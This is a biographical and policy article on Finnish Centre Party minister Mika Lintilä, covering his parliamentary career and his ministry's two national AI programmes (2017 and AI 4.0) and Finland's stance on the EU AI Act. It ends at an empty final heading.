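# Mika Lintilä: Finnish minister and his part in artificial intelligence policy

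## Career in the Centre Party, parliament and three governments

Mika Lintilä (born 15 April 1966) is a Finnish politician of the Centre Party. He has been a member of the Eduskunta, Finland's single-chamber parliament of 200 seats, since March 1999, and was a minister from December 2016 to June 2023. He was Minister of Economic Affairs, responsible for enterprise and industry, for all of that time except June to December 2019, when he was Minister of Finance. As Minister of Economic Affairs, he launched two national programmes on artificial intelligence (AI), in 2017 and 2020.

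The Centre Party began as a farmers' party and still has its base in the countryside and smaller towns. Radio Canada International's *Finland's Centre Party elects new leader* (2019) describes it as "agrarian-backed". It belongs to the ALDE Party, a European alliance of liberal parties. It led the government under Prime Minister Juha Sipilä from 2015 to 2019. It lost heavily in the April 2019 election but stayed in government until 2023 as a partner of the Social Democrats. Lintilä served under three prime ministers, two of whom were Social Democrats.

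### Background and work in parliament

Lintilä comes from Toholampi, a municipality in Central Ostrobothnia in western Finland. His father, Aaro Lintilä, was also a Centre Party member of parliament. Mika Lintilä holds a bachelor's degree in administrative sciences from the University of Tampere. Before politics he was head of finances at Pouttu, which Nordic Circular Summit's short speaker's biography, *Mika Lintilä*, describes as the country's oldest meat processing company.

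He entered Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, on 24 March 1999 for the electoral district of Vaasa, according to its page *Mika Lintilä*. Voters there have re-elected him at every election since.

Lintilä's committee work was mostly on budgets and taxes, and he brought that long experience to ministerial office. He sat on the Finance Committee, which goes through the state budget, almost without a break from 2003, and chaired its Tax Subcommittee from 2007 to 2011 and again from September 2015. He was on the Commerce Committee in his first term and returned to it in 2015. He was also a deputy member of the Committee for the Future, which looks at long-term change in society and technology, for most of his first term and a full member in the last year of that term. He returned to it for a few weeks in both 2007 and 2015. This is only weak evidence of an early interest in technology.

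### The selection of 2016

Olli Rehn stepped down as Minister of Economic Affairs in the autumn of 2016 to join the board of the Bank of Finland. The Centre Party held the post in Sipilä's three-party coalition, so it chose his successor. Its members of parliament and party board voted on 27 October. Lintilä, who was Sipilä's candidate, ran against Mauri Pekkarinen, a veteran who had been the first person to hold the office, from 2008 to 2011. Lintilä won in "a tight vote", according to Radio Canada International's *Finland gets new minister of Economic Affairs*. Because the vote was so close, Sipilä's support may well have decided it.

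Lintilä was in his fifth term in parliament and had never been a minister. He had two months to prepare before President Sauli Niinistö appointed him on 29 December 2016.

Lintilä's most urgent task was dealing with Terrafame, a state-owned nickel mine formerly called Talvivaara. The government had put 100 million euros into it that November, on top of hundreds of millions earlier. Radio Canada International reported that he had to set a schedule for finding an outside investor and prepare another plan in case nobody wanted to invest. He also had to resolve problems in the nuclear power sector, get companies to invest more and reform the rules on company ownership.

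At his first press conference as a minister, Lintilä said he expected the economy to grow by more than the 0.9 percent the Ministry of Finance had forecast for 2017. He called the ministry, which he would lead two and a half years later, a "Doomsday herald" that kept its estimates cautious on purpose. He expected traditional industry to be central to growth, alongside innovations.

### The three offices

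The dates below follow the parliament's page. Lintilä was Minister of Economic Affairs for two separate periods between 2016 and 2023, though summaries of his career often treat them as one. Between them, Katri Kulmuni, also of the Centre Party, held the post throughout Antti Rinne's government.

| Dates | Prime minister | Lintilä's office | Minister of Economic Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2016 – 5 June 2019 | Juha Sipilä | Minister of Economic Affairs | Mika Lintilä |
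| 6 June – 9 December 2019 | Antti Rinne | Minister of Finance | Katri Kulmuni |
| 10 December 2019 – 20 June 2023 | Sanna Marin | Minister of Economic Affairs | Mika Lintilä |

The Minister of Economic Affairs shares the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, known by its Finnish abbreviation TEM, with a Minister of Employment, who has separate duties. In Marin's government the Minister of Employment was Tuula Haatainen, according to the list of ministers in The Nomad Today. TEM's actions can therefore be credited to Lintilä only if they came from his part of the ministry.

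Sipilä's government changed the division of responsibilities between ministers about halfway through its term, in 2017, when it added three ministers to spread the heaviest workloads. Radio Canada International's *Finnish government* (2017) reported that Lintilä gained responsibility for state ownership, meaning the state's shareholdings in companies, while Kimmo Tiilikainen, until then Minister of Agriculture and the Environment, took on energy. The president's open letter of 5 May 2017, published as Finlex's *Tasavallan Presidentin avoin kirje valtioneuvostossa toimeenpannuista muutoksista* (2017), formally gave Lintilä matters belonging to the Prime Minister's Office and Tiilikainen matters belonging to TEM.

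For the last two years of Lintilä's first term, another minister, Tiilikainen, handled energy within Lintilä's ministry. Tiilikainen still had energy in his title when the government left office, according to Finlex's *Republikens Presidents öppna brev om statsrådsskifte* (2019), the letter that released its members. Nuclear power had been among Lintilä's responsibilities in December 2016, but it presumably went to Tiilikainen with the rest of energy little more than four months later.

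### His record outside AI

Lintilä's responsibility in his first term is easiest to establish for state ownership, a portfolio he held from May 2017. In March 2018 Solidium, the state's holding company, invested about a billion dollars in the network equipment maker Nokia, which gave Finland more influence over the company. In June 2018 the state sold part of its stake in Neste, an oil refiner and biofuel producer, also for about a billion dollars. Lintilä was more closely connected to the Neste sale than to the Nokia purchase, because Solidium's own board makes its investments, but both deals fit an ownership policy he oversaw.

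He also tried to bring a battery industry to Finland. When the Centre Party chose him as finance minister, a short Bloomberg report, *Finland's Economy Minister Lintila Becomes Finance Minister* (Pohjanpalo, 2019), highlighted his work on the AI strategy and the promotion of batteries as economy minister. Pohjanpalo wrote that Lintilä "sought to promote" the battery industry, which leaves open how much he achieved, and called him a long-time proponent of entrepreneurs.

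Lintilä also had the smaller duty of chairing the National Bioeconomy Panel, which TEM had set up in November 2015 to run until April 2019. *Biotalouspaneelin kokoonpano 260218* (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2018), the ministry's membership list, lists him as first chair and Tiilikainen as second chair. Rehn had chaired the panel's October 2016 meeting with Tiilikainen, so Lintilä seems to have taken over the role from Rehn along with the ministerial post.

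After the Centre Party's defeat in April 2019, Sipilä ceased to be prime minister, but Lintilä remained in government. Rinne, a Social Democrat, formed a five-party cabinet of 19 ministers, five of them from the Centre Party. Lintilä became finance minister, the most senior of the party's posts. He was also the prime minister's deputy, according to The Nomad Today's *The new Government of Finland appointed*. He held that second role for only three months. Sipilä gave up the party leadership in September, and Kulmuni beat the defence minister, Antti Kaikkonen, by 1,092 votes to 829 to replace him. She became deputy prime minister within days, while Lintilä remained finance minister.

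His half-year there coincided with Finland's turn in the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet. Lintilä therefore chaired the Economic and Financial Affairs Council, the regular meeting of EU finance ministers. The chair steers the agenda and looks for compromises but has no extra vote.

Lintilä drew attention abroad for a proposal outside the council's usual business. While large fires were burning in the Amazon rainforest, he called on the EU to block imports of Brazilian beef and consider suspending soybean imports, to pressure President Jair Bolsonaro. This was a public demand, not a decision, because EU finance ministers do not set the Union's trade policy.

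Rinne's government collapsed in December 2019. Marin, another Social Democrat, took over with the same five parties, and the Centre Party swapped the posts of two of its ministers. Kulmuni, as party leader, moved to finance, and Lintilä returned to economic affairs.

Energy was a much larger part of the job the second time. Marin's cabinet had no separate energy minister, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made both the electricity supply and a partly Russian-owned nuclear plant planned at Pyhäjoki, in northern Finland, urgent issues. On the eve of the invasion, a report listed on Radio Canada International's news page *Mika Lintilä* said that the Defence Ministry would make a new security assessment of the project, which Lintilä had no authority over. His ministry prepares the licences for nuclear plants, and the government as a whole grants them. Fennovoima, the company behind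 the plant, cancelled its contract with the Russian supplier in May 2022 and withdrew its licence application before the government decided on it.

Much of the work on the following winter's energy crisis fell to Lintilä. When Kaikkonen was about to take paternity leave from the Defence Ministry, Annika Saarikko, by then party leader and finance minister, proposed that Lintilä run defence as well for a couple of months. She dropped the idea the same day. She told MTV Uutiset that the recent debate about the energy crisis and the price of electricity had changed her mind, and that she wanted the energy crisis and the preparations for NATO membership each to have a minister's full attention. The party chose Mikko Savola, a member of parliament, to stand in at defence instead.

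### In opposition since 2023

After the 2023 election, Petteri Orpo of the conservative National Coalition Party formed a government without the Centre Party. Three Finns Party ministers have since held Lintilä's old post, most recently Sakari Puisto.

In the summer and autumn of 2023, Lintilä returned to the kind of work he had done before 2016. He took seats on the Finance Committee, its Tax Subcommittee and the Grand Committee, which deals with EU matters. He also became chair of the Subcommittee for Education and Science and joined the supervisory board of Sitra, a public innovation fund that answers to parliament. In September 2024 he joined the Finnish delegation to the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

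In the autumn of 2026, with an election approaching, he was speaking mainly about public finances. In October he criticised the Ministry of Finance for publishing long lists of possible savings drawn up by its officials. He would have preferred shorter papers that indicate a direction, according to *Mika Lintilä perää VM:ltä vastuullisuutta säästölistoissa* (Pohjolainen, 2026), an article in the Centre Party's newspaper Suomenmaa. He also rejected the National Coalition's line on spending cuts and predicted that it would never be carried out. Now a former finance minister, he was quarrelling publicly with the ministry's officials for the second time in ten years.

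On 14 November, Lintilä criticised the government itself, arguing that Orpo's cabinet would leave its successor a larger state debt and also a "reform debt" of necessary changes that become harder and more expensive the longer a government delays them. *Keskustan Lintilä* (Heikkilä, 2026), also in Suomenmaa, gives one example from his own field in parliament. Lintilä complained that the government had failed to build a comprehensive model for lifelong learning, although some of its members liked to think of themselves as the educated wing of the centre-right.

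The Centre Party's Central Ostrobothnia district had already named Lintilä and three others in October as candidates for the spring 2027 parliamentary election (Lankinen, 2026, *Keskustan Keski-Pohjanmaan piiri nimesi eduskuntavaaliehdokkaansa*). If he wins, it will be his eighth term for Vaasa.

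## How artificial intelligence became the work of his ministry

Lintilä had been Minister of Economic Affairs for less than five months when he launched Finland's first national artificial intelligence programme in May 2017. AI went to his ministry because Sipilä's government saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth. The government's "key projects" for its term included making Finnish business more competitive through digitalisation. The preface to the programme's final report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), lists AI itself as a key project, but a later chapter mentions only the broader digitalisation project. The later chapter is probably more exact, since the government chose its key projects in 2015 and AI came under them two years later.

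Lintilä's decision of 18 May 2017 gave the programme the purpose of making AI and robotics a foundation for the success of Finnish companies. Finland was to become the best country in the world at applying AI, rather than inventing it. The outside experts he appointed argued in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland’s Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that up to two-thirds of economic growth comes from the ability to use new technology. They also cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that ranked Finland second among 11 developed countries for the growth AI could bring.

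TEM was also a practical choice because it could start a programme about companies using AI without a new institution. It was already responsible for VTT, the state's technical research centre, and for Tekes, the agency that funded companies' research and development and became part of Business Finland in January 2018.

### Digital policy in other ministries

Lintilä was never in charge of digitalisation as a whole. The table shows how the work was divided in 2017–2019, according to the programme's two main reports and the European Commission's February 2020 country report, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*.

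| Ministry | Its part in digital and AI policy |
|---|---|
| Economic Affairs and Employment | The Artificial Intelligence Programme, innovation funding for companies, employment services, attracting foreign experts |
| Finance | Information technology in public administration, AuroraAI, common standards for public data, the government's report on information policy |
| Transport and Communications | MyData, an approach that gives people control over data about themselves |
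| Education and Culture | Schools and universities, computing and data infrastructure for research |
| Social Affairs and Health | Reuse of health and social care data, a programme for AI and robotics in care |
| Prime Minister's Office | The Ecosystem Forum, where officials, companies and researchers looked for obstacles to digitalisation |

The Ministry of Finance had the largest share of the AI work outside TEM, and it came closest to coordinating all of it. KPMG's *Ministeriöiden toimenpiteet ja hankkeet tekoälyn ja tietopolitiikan alueilla* (2018), a survey of every ministry's work on AI and information policy, carries the finance ministry's name. Lintilä's programme contributed to a report to parliament about the ethical use of information, but the finance ministry led the work. The government adopted the report on 5 December 2018. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's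 *Proposal for establishing information policy as a new policy sector in Finland*, the government intended the report to open a new policy sector across all ministries.

The experts Lintilä appointed thought this arrangement too loose. In 2017 they proposed a team of AI and digitalisation specialists directly under the prime minister, with its own powers and resources, to press the ministries to make progress. The actions they listed as taken in 2019 include no such team. Who should lead technology policy was still unsettled in October 2026, when the industry association Teknologiateollisuus (Technology Industries of Finland) reviewed five parties' new programmes and found that none addressed the question (Teknologiateollisuus' *Puolueet löysivät tekoälyn, mutta kuka johtaisi teknologiapolitiikkaa?* (2026)).

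### The steering group and its mandate

On 18 May 2017 Lintilä appointed a steering group of ten people to prepare a proposal for the programme. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia and chaired the board of the packaging company Huhtamäki. The deputy chair, Ilona Lundström, was a senior official in TEM's enterprise and innovation department.

Five of the other eight members came from business, among them an equity investor and a manager at the car maker Valmet Automotive. Antti Vasara ran VTT, and Taina Kulmala came from the Prime Minister's Office. The remaining member was Samuel Kaski, a professor at Aalto University. *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland’s AI future* (Ahlgren, 2017) announced his appointment on 26 May. The finance, transport and education ministries had no seat, although a finance ministry specialist worked in the secretariat.

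According to an appendix to the 2017 report, the group's mandate was to describe the state of AI and robotics in Finland and abroad, propose a national goal and the measures needed to reach it, and design a way of carrying them out. Lintilä asked it to pay special attention to innovation, changes in working life and training. He also asked it to propose how to expand its own task and membership so that it could later deal with the wider social effects of digitalisation. The group was advisory and had no budget to distribute, and its term ended with the Sipilä government's.

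The group condensed its assignment into four questions:

1. How can the public and private sectors best support companies in producing innovations based on AI?
2. How can data-driven businesses benefit from reusing the public sector's data?
3. How will AI affect individuals, the future of work and society more widely?
4. What must the public sector do to prepare?

Sub-groups did much of the detailed work. The first three covered expertise and innovations, chaired by Mika Vehviläinen of the cargo-handling company Cargotec; data and the platform economy, chaired by Kimmo Alkio of the software company Tieto; and the transformation of society and work, chaired by Osmo Soininvaara, a former leader of the Greens. A fourth, on ethics, started in spring 2018 under Meeri Haataja. DigiNYT, a body that had followed public-sector digitalisation since 2013, contributed the part on public services. Sources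 differ on the number of sub-groups, depending on the date and on whether they include DigiNYT. The first three had 64 participants in 2017, and more than 100 experts had taken part by 2019.

### The eight key actions and three more

The steering group met five times before publishing its first report on 23 October 2017, at Finlandia Hall in Helsinki. It also held an open workshop for 72 experts and put seven questions to the public online, which drew only 46 answers. The English edition followed on 18 December.

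The report recommended eight "key actions". The group added the last three in the list below during 2018 and 2019.

1. Make companies more competitive through AI.
2. Use data effectively in all sectors.
3. Make AI quicker and easier to adopt.
4. Secure top-level expertise and attract experts from abroad.
5. Make bold decisions and investments.
6. Build the world's best public services.
7. Find new models of cooperation.
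8. Make Finland a forerunner in AI.
9. Prepare for changes in the nature of work.
10. Steer AI in a direction based on trust and centred on people.
11. Prepare for security challenges.

Under the first of these headings, the programme brought together 15 "ecosystems", which are groups of companies, research organisations and sometimes public bodies working on a common problem. One dealt with autonomous shipping, another with smart buildings. The programme gave them expert help, support in applying for funds and a chance to compare experiences. People from more than 100 organisations took part, and they reported that companies had more trouble seeing what AI could do for their business and finding specialists than dealing with the technology itself.

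Doctors at public hospitals who helped develop a system had less time for patients, and their employers measured performance by patient work. Under procurement law, a hospital might also have to put a product out to tender after helping a company develop it. The steering group recommended a review of the law.

The group's position on data changed. In 2017 it wanted legislation based on the importance of data to business, "not on data protection first". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, and the final report puts much more weight on people's control over their own data. It also identifies a gap in the regulation. People have a right to move their data from one organisation to another only if the first organisation processes it on the basis of consent or a contract. Public authorities mostly process data because a law requires them to, so the right seldom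 covers the data they hold. The group proposed a "regulatory sandbox", a restricted trial with volunteers in which authorities could test new services and the rules for them at the same time.

The best-known result under the fourth action was *Elements of AI*, a free online course for the general public. More than 100,000 people took it within a few months. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor created the course, and TEM at most promoted it.

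The eighth action was largely diplomatic, and Lintilä was directly involved. In October 2018 TEM and the European Commission organised AI Forum, a ministerial conference that he hosted with Commissioners Jyrki Katainen and Mariya Gabriel. Political leaders from 22 countries were represented. The Commission had already chosen Ala-Pietilä to chair its own expert group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the EU.

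The three later actions addressed questions that the 2017 report had left for follow-up. Soininvaara's sub-group published a report on work in June 2018, and Haataja's sub-group challenged companies to write ethical principles for their use of AI. The programme itself did the least on security. The final report distinguishes malicious uses of AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI that makes mistakes, but most of the measures it lists belonged to other bodies, such as the National Emergency Supply Agency.

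### Proposals, money and results

The final report needs careful reading as a record of achievement, because the steering group and its secretariat wrote it about their own work. They acknowledge that the "actions taken" include projects that were already running independently of the programme. Most of the report's figures are for money committed and organisations involved, which are weak evidence of whether companies became more productive. Five cases show how far the proposals got by spring 2019.

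Business Finland's AI funding was the largest sum paid out and the one most closely tied to Lintilä, because the agency belonged to his ministry's field. Its AI Business programme began in early 2018. That year it put 34 million euros of public money into 115 projects, an average of about 300,000 euros each, which made it the agency's biggest programme. It could grant up to 100 million euros over four years. It could also lend 60 million over the first two years to "Growth Engines", companies building digital platforms that aimed at more than a billion euros in new business, exports or investment. Five companies had received such funding.

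The steering group had asked for a permanent increase of 100 million euros in innovation funding from 2019. The authorisation was for the same amount, but it was spread over four years and went to one programme, so it does not show that the government granted the increase. Tekes was already preparing the programme when the group made its recommendations, so the group did not originate it, though it may have helped to win support for it.

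In 2017 the steering group called for an international research hub and gave the task to the education ministry and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (TEM). Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT prepared the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) in 2018 and launched it in early 2019. Its public grant of 8.3 million euros for 2019–2022 came from the Academy of Finland, the state research funder, which falls under the education ministry. FCAI expected total funding to reach 250 million euros over eight years, including contributions from the host institutions and other partners. The steering group called the Academy's grant "far from sufficient" for international competition.

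The AI accelerator came from a team under the programme's data sub-group. Finnish organisations ran many small AI experiments but rarely turned them into working systems, and the accelerator was meant to help them do so. Under the 2017 plan, 10 to 15 companies would contribute data and money, universities would supply research, and a neutral body would supply computing power. The accelerator was due to launch in early 2018.

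The accelerator started in August 2018 in a different form, run by Teknologiateollisuus. Small groups of companies worked on related applications for six months, in three-week stages, and shared what they learned. The first group began in October with Finnish speech technology and included the telecoms company Elisa, the media company Alma Media and the retailer S Group. Two more groups started in March 2019, one on recommendation systems and one on contracts. The first group was not due to present its products until May, so the final report could not evaluate them. It concludes that the accelerator could not meet the needs of the whole business sector on its own.

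The 2017 report proposed an "Aurora assistant", a network of customer-service robots that would pass people's requests between public bodies. It was based on a service at the Finnish Immigration Service. The Ministry of Finance broadened the idea into AuroraAI, which would suggest services to people at particular points in their lives.

A preliminary study of AuroraAI ran from September 2018 to February 2019, and the government put one million euros into the study and its pilots in 2018. The pilots covered moving to a place of study, getting a foothold in working life, and the wellbeing of children and parents when family relationships change. The work produced a first trial version of the network and a plan for 2019–2023. The study also found that the law on sharing and combining personal data was a serious difficulty. AuroraAI, which belonged to another ministry, was still a prototype when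 the programme ended.

The state development company Vake was prepared to invest up to 100 million euros a year in AI if it found suitable projects. This was the most impressive figure, but Vake had the fewest results, and in 2019 it was only about to begin operating. Lintilä was connected to Vake through his responsibility for state ownership, since the Prime Minister's Office supervised the company. Marin's government turned Vake into a climate fund in 2020, so the sum is best read as an intention that was soon superseded.

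Business Finland's funding and the accelerator are the strongest results of the programme's business side. FCAI and AuroraAI also followed the programme's recommendations, but other funders and ministries carried them forward.

### Was Finland first in the EU?

The ministry's final report describes Finland as "among the first EU countries" to draw up a national AI programme, and lists France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany as others with AI strategies by 2019. Finland is sometimes described more strongly, as the first EU country with a national AI strategy.

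Part of the confusion arises because sources date different events. The OECD's database of AI policies dates the appointment of the steering group to May 2017, when Finland had a goal but no strategy. The European Commission dates the strategy to October 2017, when the Finnish report came out. Digital Watch's *Finland’s Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives December 2017, the date of the English translation. October is the best date for the strategy itself.

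Whether Finland was the first EU country with an artificial intelligence strategy depends on what counts as a strategy. In the October document, the ministry published a steering group's recommendations. If recommendations count, France had presented its own set, France IA, in March 2017, and an independent review for the British government came out about a week before the Finnish report, while the United Kingdom was still an EU member. If a government must have formally adopted the plan, the October report does not clearly qualify. Finland has a better claim to be the first EU country to combine a published national plan with a standing programme to carry it out, but "among the first" is safer.

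### The final report and the change of government

The steering group had planned to deliver its final report in April 2019, the month of the parliamentary election. The text refers to April as in the future, so the group must have finished most of it while Lintilä was at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. The English edition is dated 12 June 2019, six days after he became finance minister.

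The report leaves the next stage to "the next Government" and the network of people who had taken part. It calls for four steps within 12 months: clearer rules on the use of data, more online courses for working adults, continuation of the accelerator, and a study of whether every Finn of working age could have a voucher or account to pay for training. It also recommends that a group from the public and private sectors monitor whether the programme is meeting its aims. At TEM, Kulmuni would now decide whether to adopt these recommendations.

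## The AI 4.0 programme and European AI rules, 2020 to 2023

Lintilä became minister of economic affairs again in December 2019 and started a second AI programme, AI 4.0, in November 2020. It was aimed mainly at manufacturers, especially small and medium-sized ones, and covered digital technology in general as much as AI. From April 2021 his ministry also had to prepare Finland's position on the European Union's AI Act, the world's first proposal for a general law on AI.

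### The appointment of November 2020

Lintilä's decision appointing the steering group, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelman ohjausryhmän asettaminen* (2020), is dated 11 November 2020 and starts the group's term on 13 November. Later TEM reports give the 13th as the appointment date, but the 11th is the better date because it comes from the decision itself.

Officials at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (TEM) began preparing the programme in autumn 2019, when Kulmuni was minister and Lintilä had not yet returned to the post, according to the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2021), the group's first interim report. By the time Lintilä appointed the group, the officials had a digitalisation strategy for industry and a study of how companies could create value from data.

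The decision describes three problems: Finnish companies invested relatively little in digital technology, small and medium-sized firms were slow to find new ways of creating value, and nobody was leading the "fourth industrial revolution", the transformation of production and services by digital technology, in a coordinated way. TEM's closing report on the programme, Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma (2023), adds a fourth, low investment in research and development. The programme was also part of the recovery from the pandemic.

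The decision listed AI alongside robotics, 3D printing, quantum computing and virtual reality, and it allowed measures for service industries as well as manufacturing. The programme was focusing on manufacturing by the time of the first interim report in April 2021.

The chair, Jussi Herlin, came from the lift maker Kone. Ilona Lundström of TEM was deputy chair, as she had been in the first programme. The other ten members included people from the retailer Kesko, the forestry company Stora Enso, the quantum computer maker IQM and two universities. None of them ran a machine shop or a similar small manufacturer, although Joonas Mikkilä of the Federation of Finnish Enterprises later chaired the working group on small firms.

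Lintilä gave the group four tasks: describe the state of digitalisation in Finland and abroad, propose a national goal, propose the measures needed to reach it during that government's term, and design a way to carry them out and guide the work. The group reported to him. His decision did not mention a budget.

### From five challenges to 11 measures

The first interim report came out on 26 April 2021. It identified five challenges, which the second report, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Suomesta voittaja kaksoisiirtymässä* (2021), repeats:

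1. Finland had no single strategy for the fourth industrial revolution.
2. People expected digitalisation to help solve environmental and other sustainability problems.
3. Finland had strong digital skills, but competition was getting tougher and companies still invested too little.
4. Europe was pursuing a more active innovation and industrial policy.
5. Industry had a severe shortage of digital experts.

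The group used these to set its goal of making Finland "a winner in twin transition", meaning the combined digital and green transitions of industry. It set up working groups on technology leadership, the digital green transition, small firms, EU cooperation and communication. They held their first joint meeting on 17 August 2021, nine months after Lintilä's decision.

By December 2021 the working groups had produced 86 proposals. Some were large, such as founding a Finnish institute in ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres. Others concerned the everyday work of several ministries, such as faster permits for foreign experts and AI lessons in basic education. The groups spent much of 2022 reducing the list to 11 measures.

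The final report, *Finland as a leader in the twin transition* (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2022), appeared in Finnish on 24 October 2022, according to its publication record. The English edition, *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland, 2022), followed in December. The report's vision is that Finnish industry will be clean, efficient and digital in 2030. Its 11 measures cover research and investment in key technologies, digital skills in small industrial firms, and Finland's international position.

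The shorter list was easier to present, but several targets became vaguer or easier between the two reports.

| Indicator | December 2021 | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's EU rank for companies' use of AI | From 19th to the top six | Stay third or improve |
| Finland's rank for talent in the Global AI Index | From 16th to the top five | From 13th to the top five |
| Growth of the data market | From 3 to 15 percent a year | Growth, with no figure |
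| Companies' use of supercomputers at CSC, the state and universities' computing centre | Double every year | Growth in domestic use, with no figure |
| Growth of research and development spending | 30 percent a year for AI that runs on or near devices | 30 percent a year for all key technologies |

The figures in the first row probably come from two versions of the same EU index, since the 2021 version counted only companies that used at least two AI technologies. Either way, Finland could meet the new target without improving. The target in the last row, by contrast, became far more ambitious. The ELLIS institute also became less certain, as the final report says Finland should "consider" it if resources permit.

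### Digital agents, a data programme and an AI envoy

The proposal that most directly addressed the programme's original problem was for "digital agents". Many small manufacturers do not know which public services could help them digitalise, or which supplier to choose. An agent would review a firm's digital development and investment needs and direct it to suitable services. Firms would also meet in peer groups to compare projects, including what went wrong. A development forum would put firms in touch with service providers but sell nothing itself. Another programme, WORK2030, included a pilot of the agents in autumn 2022.

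The growth programme for the data economy was meant to help companies make more use of industrial data. Business Finland, or another body close to companies, would bring together large firms, start-ups and researchers. Participants would get expertise, tools and incentives to try out data-based business models, and help joining the EU's "data spaces", where organisations share data under common rules. The plan drew on earlier work by Sitra and on a data accelerator run by Technology Industries of Finland.

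Under the third proposal, Finland would ask the European Commission to appoint a high-level "AI Envoy" under the next commissioner for industry or the digital market. The envoy would encourage companies across Europe to use AI. Finland would try to get a Finn chosen, as part of a wider aim of getting more Finns into influential positions in the EU.

The report names organisations to carry out most of the measures but does not specify funding amounts. It also proposes a permanent roundtable of ministries, companies, trade unions and researchers, with its own secretariat, to keep work on the plan going after spring 2023. The steering group saw a risk that its measures and those of similar programmes would otherwise remain unconnected.

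### The steering group's review of its own work

The steering group held its 17th and last meeting on 3 February 2023, a week before the closing seminar. Few members had found time to answer a questionnaire about the programme, so the group discussed the programme at the meeting instead. The minutes, Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelman ohjausryhmä's *17. kokous* (2023), are unusually frank for a government programme.

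Members thought AI 4.0 had been more strategy work than a programme. The word "programme" had made some people outside central government expect something very concrete, such as a budget. Some members also wanted more practical work, and thought the method of goals and measurable results used at the start could have helped. According to the minutes, the appointment had come half a year late, which made the work more strategic than planned.

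The delay can explain only part of this. After the appointment, another nine months passed before the working groups met, and the final report came out five months before the programme ended. Lintilä had asked for measures to be taken during that government's term, but he got a plan for 2030 that depended mostly on the next government.

Other comments were more favourable. Some members found the term long, but others thought they had needed that time to build a shared understanding. Members also said that remote meetings had made it harder to become a close group, but that the working groups had been a good way to organise the subject. The meeting concluded that the programme's message had reached people outside the steering group. The minutes contain no evidence for this, and the main publicity campaign for small firms, four short videos about companies that had benefited from digital technology,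 was still unfinished.

The first programme's results included 34 million euros from Business Finland for AI projects in a single year. AI 4.0 has no comparable result, and by March 2023 it had mainly produced reports, contacts and a guide to working in EU networks.

### Finland's position on the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, five days before the programme's first interim report. The proposal sorted uses of AI by the harm they could do. It would ban a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks throughout a system's life, keep automatic logs and ensure that a person could stop the system. Most other uses would remain unrestricted.

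TEM led the preparation of Finland's position. On 27 May 2021 Lintilä signed the government's letter submitting the proposal to parliament (Valtioneuvosto 2021). TEM also wrote a memo, *Komission tiedonanto* (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö 2021), on the policy paper that the Commission had published with the proposal. In it Finland supported a common European approach centred on people and trust, and called for attention to equality and non-discrimination. Finland also wanted the EU to be a good place to develop AI and attract investment, with help for small firms and as little administration as possible. It held that companies from outside the EU should follow the same rules in the EU market as European ones.

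Parliament's Grand Committee unanimously agreed with the government's position, according to the Parliament of Finland's *The Grand Committee issues a statement on the harmonised regulation of artificial intelligence*.

By October 2022 the member states had rewritten much of the proposal, and Finland's requests had become more specific. Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *U-jatkokirje* (2022), a follow-up memo to parliament, sets them out:

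- The definition of AI should cover only systems that are genuinely AI, and leave out "rule-based automation", which applies rules written by people without any discretion of its own.
- Negotiators should not widen the law's scope without a proper assessment of the effects.
- The rules on testing AI in real conditions should make testing possible in practice, without heavy procedures.
- Requirements for general-purpose AI, which people can use for many different tasks, should be proportionate, and the law should make clear who is responsible when such a system becomes part of a high-risk one.
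- The law should not burden people who use AI privately at home.

Most of these requests were for a narrower and lighter law, but Finland also wanted negotiators to consider the fundamental rights of people affected by general-purpose AI. It wanted the requirements of good administration and equal treatment to still apply when public authorities tested high-risk systems.

Finland had a practical reason to care about rule-based automation. In September 2022 the government had sent parliament a bill to allow automated decisions in public administration, but only those based on rules that people had written. If the AI Act had counted such systems as AI, it could have affected the new Finnish law.

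The introductory recitals of the October 2022 compromise text already excluded rule-based automation. The question was still open when Lintilä's term was ending. In slides from May 2023, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö (2023) described the exclusion as unclear, apparently in the European Parliament's version. The final regulation of 2024 includes the exclusion in its recitals. Finland therefore got what it wanted on this point, though other member states had also pressed for a narrower definition.

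Finland criticised the lack of impact assessments, but its own work partly lacked them too. TEM had not estimated what the act would cost the Finnish economy, because it expected the main provisions to change. It commissioned a study of the EU's new digital laws, but *EU:n digisäädösten liiketoimintavaikutukset* (Paavola 2022) looked mainly at the business opportunities the laws could create for small firms.

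The clearest evidence of Lintilä's involvement in this work is his signature on the letter of May 2021. It confirms that he was the responsible minister but does not establish that he shaped the position. Officials wrote the memos, and the government's EU committee of ministers discussed the letter before he signed it. Lundström and another official, Maria Hauptmann, signed the covering letter of October 2022 from Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö. They also signed the ministry's next *U-jatkokirje*, in September 2023, under a different government. In Brussels, the act went to the EU's telecommunications ministers, among whom the Minister of Transport and Communications normally represents Finland.

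Some of the small group of officials who worked on the act also worked on AI 4.0. Lundström was the programme's deputy chair, and Kristine Alanko, who worked on the memos of 2021 and 2022, was in its secretariat. Lintilä had a more visible part in the programme. He appointed its group, received the group's reports and gave the opening address when it presented its interim results, according to the event's programme, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Suomesta voittaja kaksoissiirtymässä*.

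### Developments since June 2023

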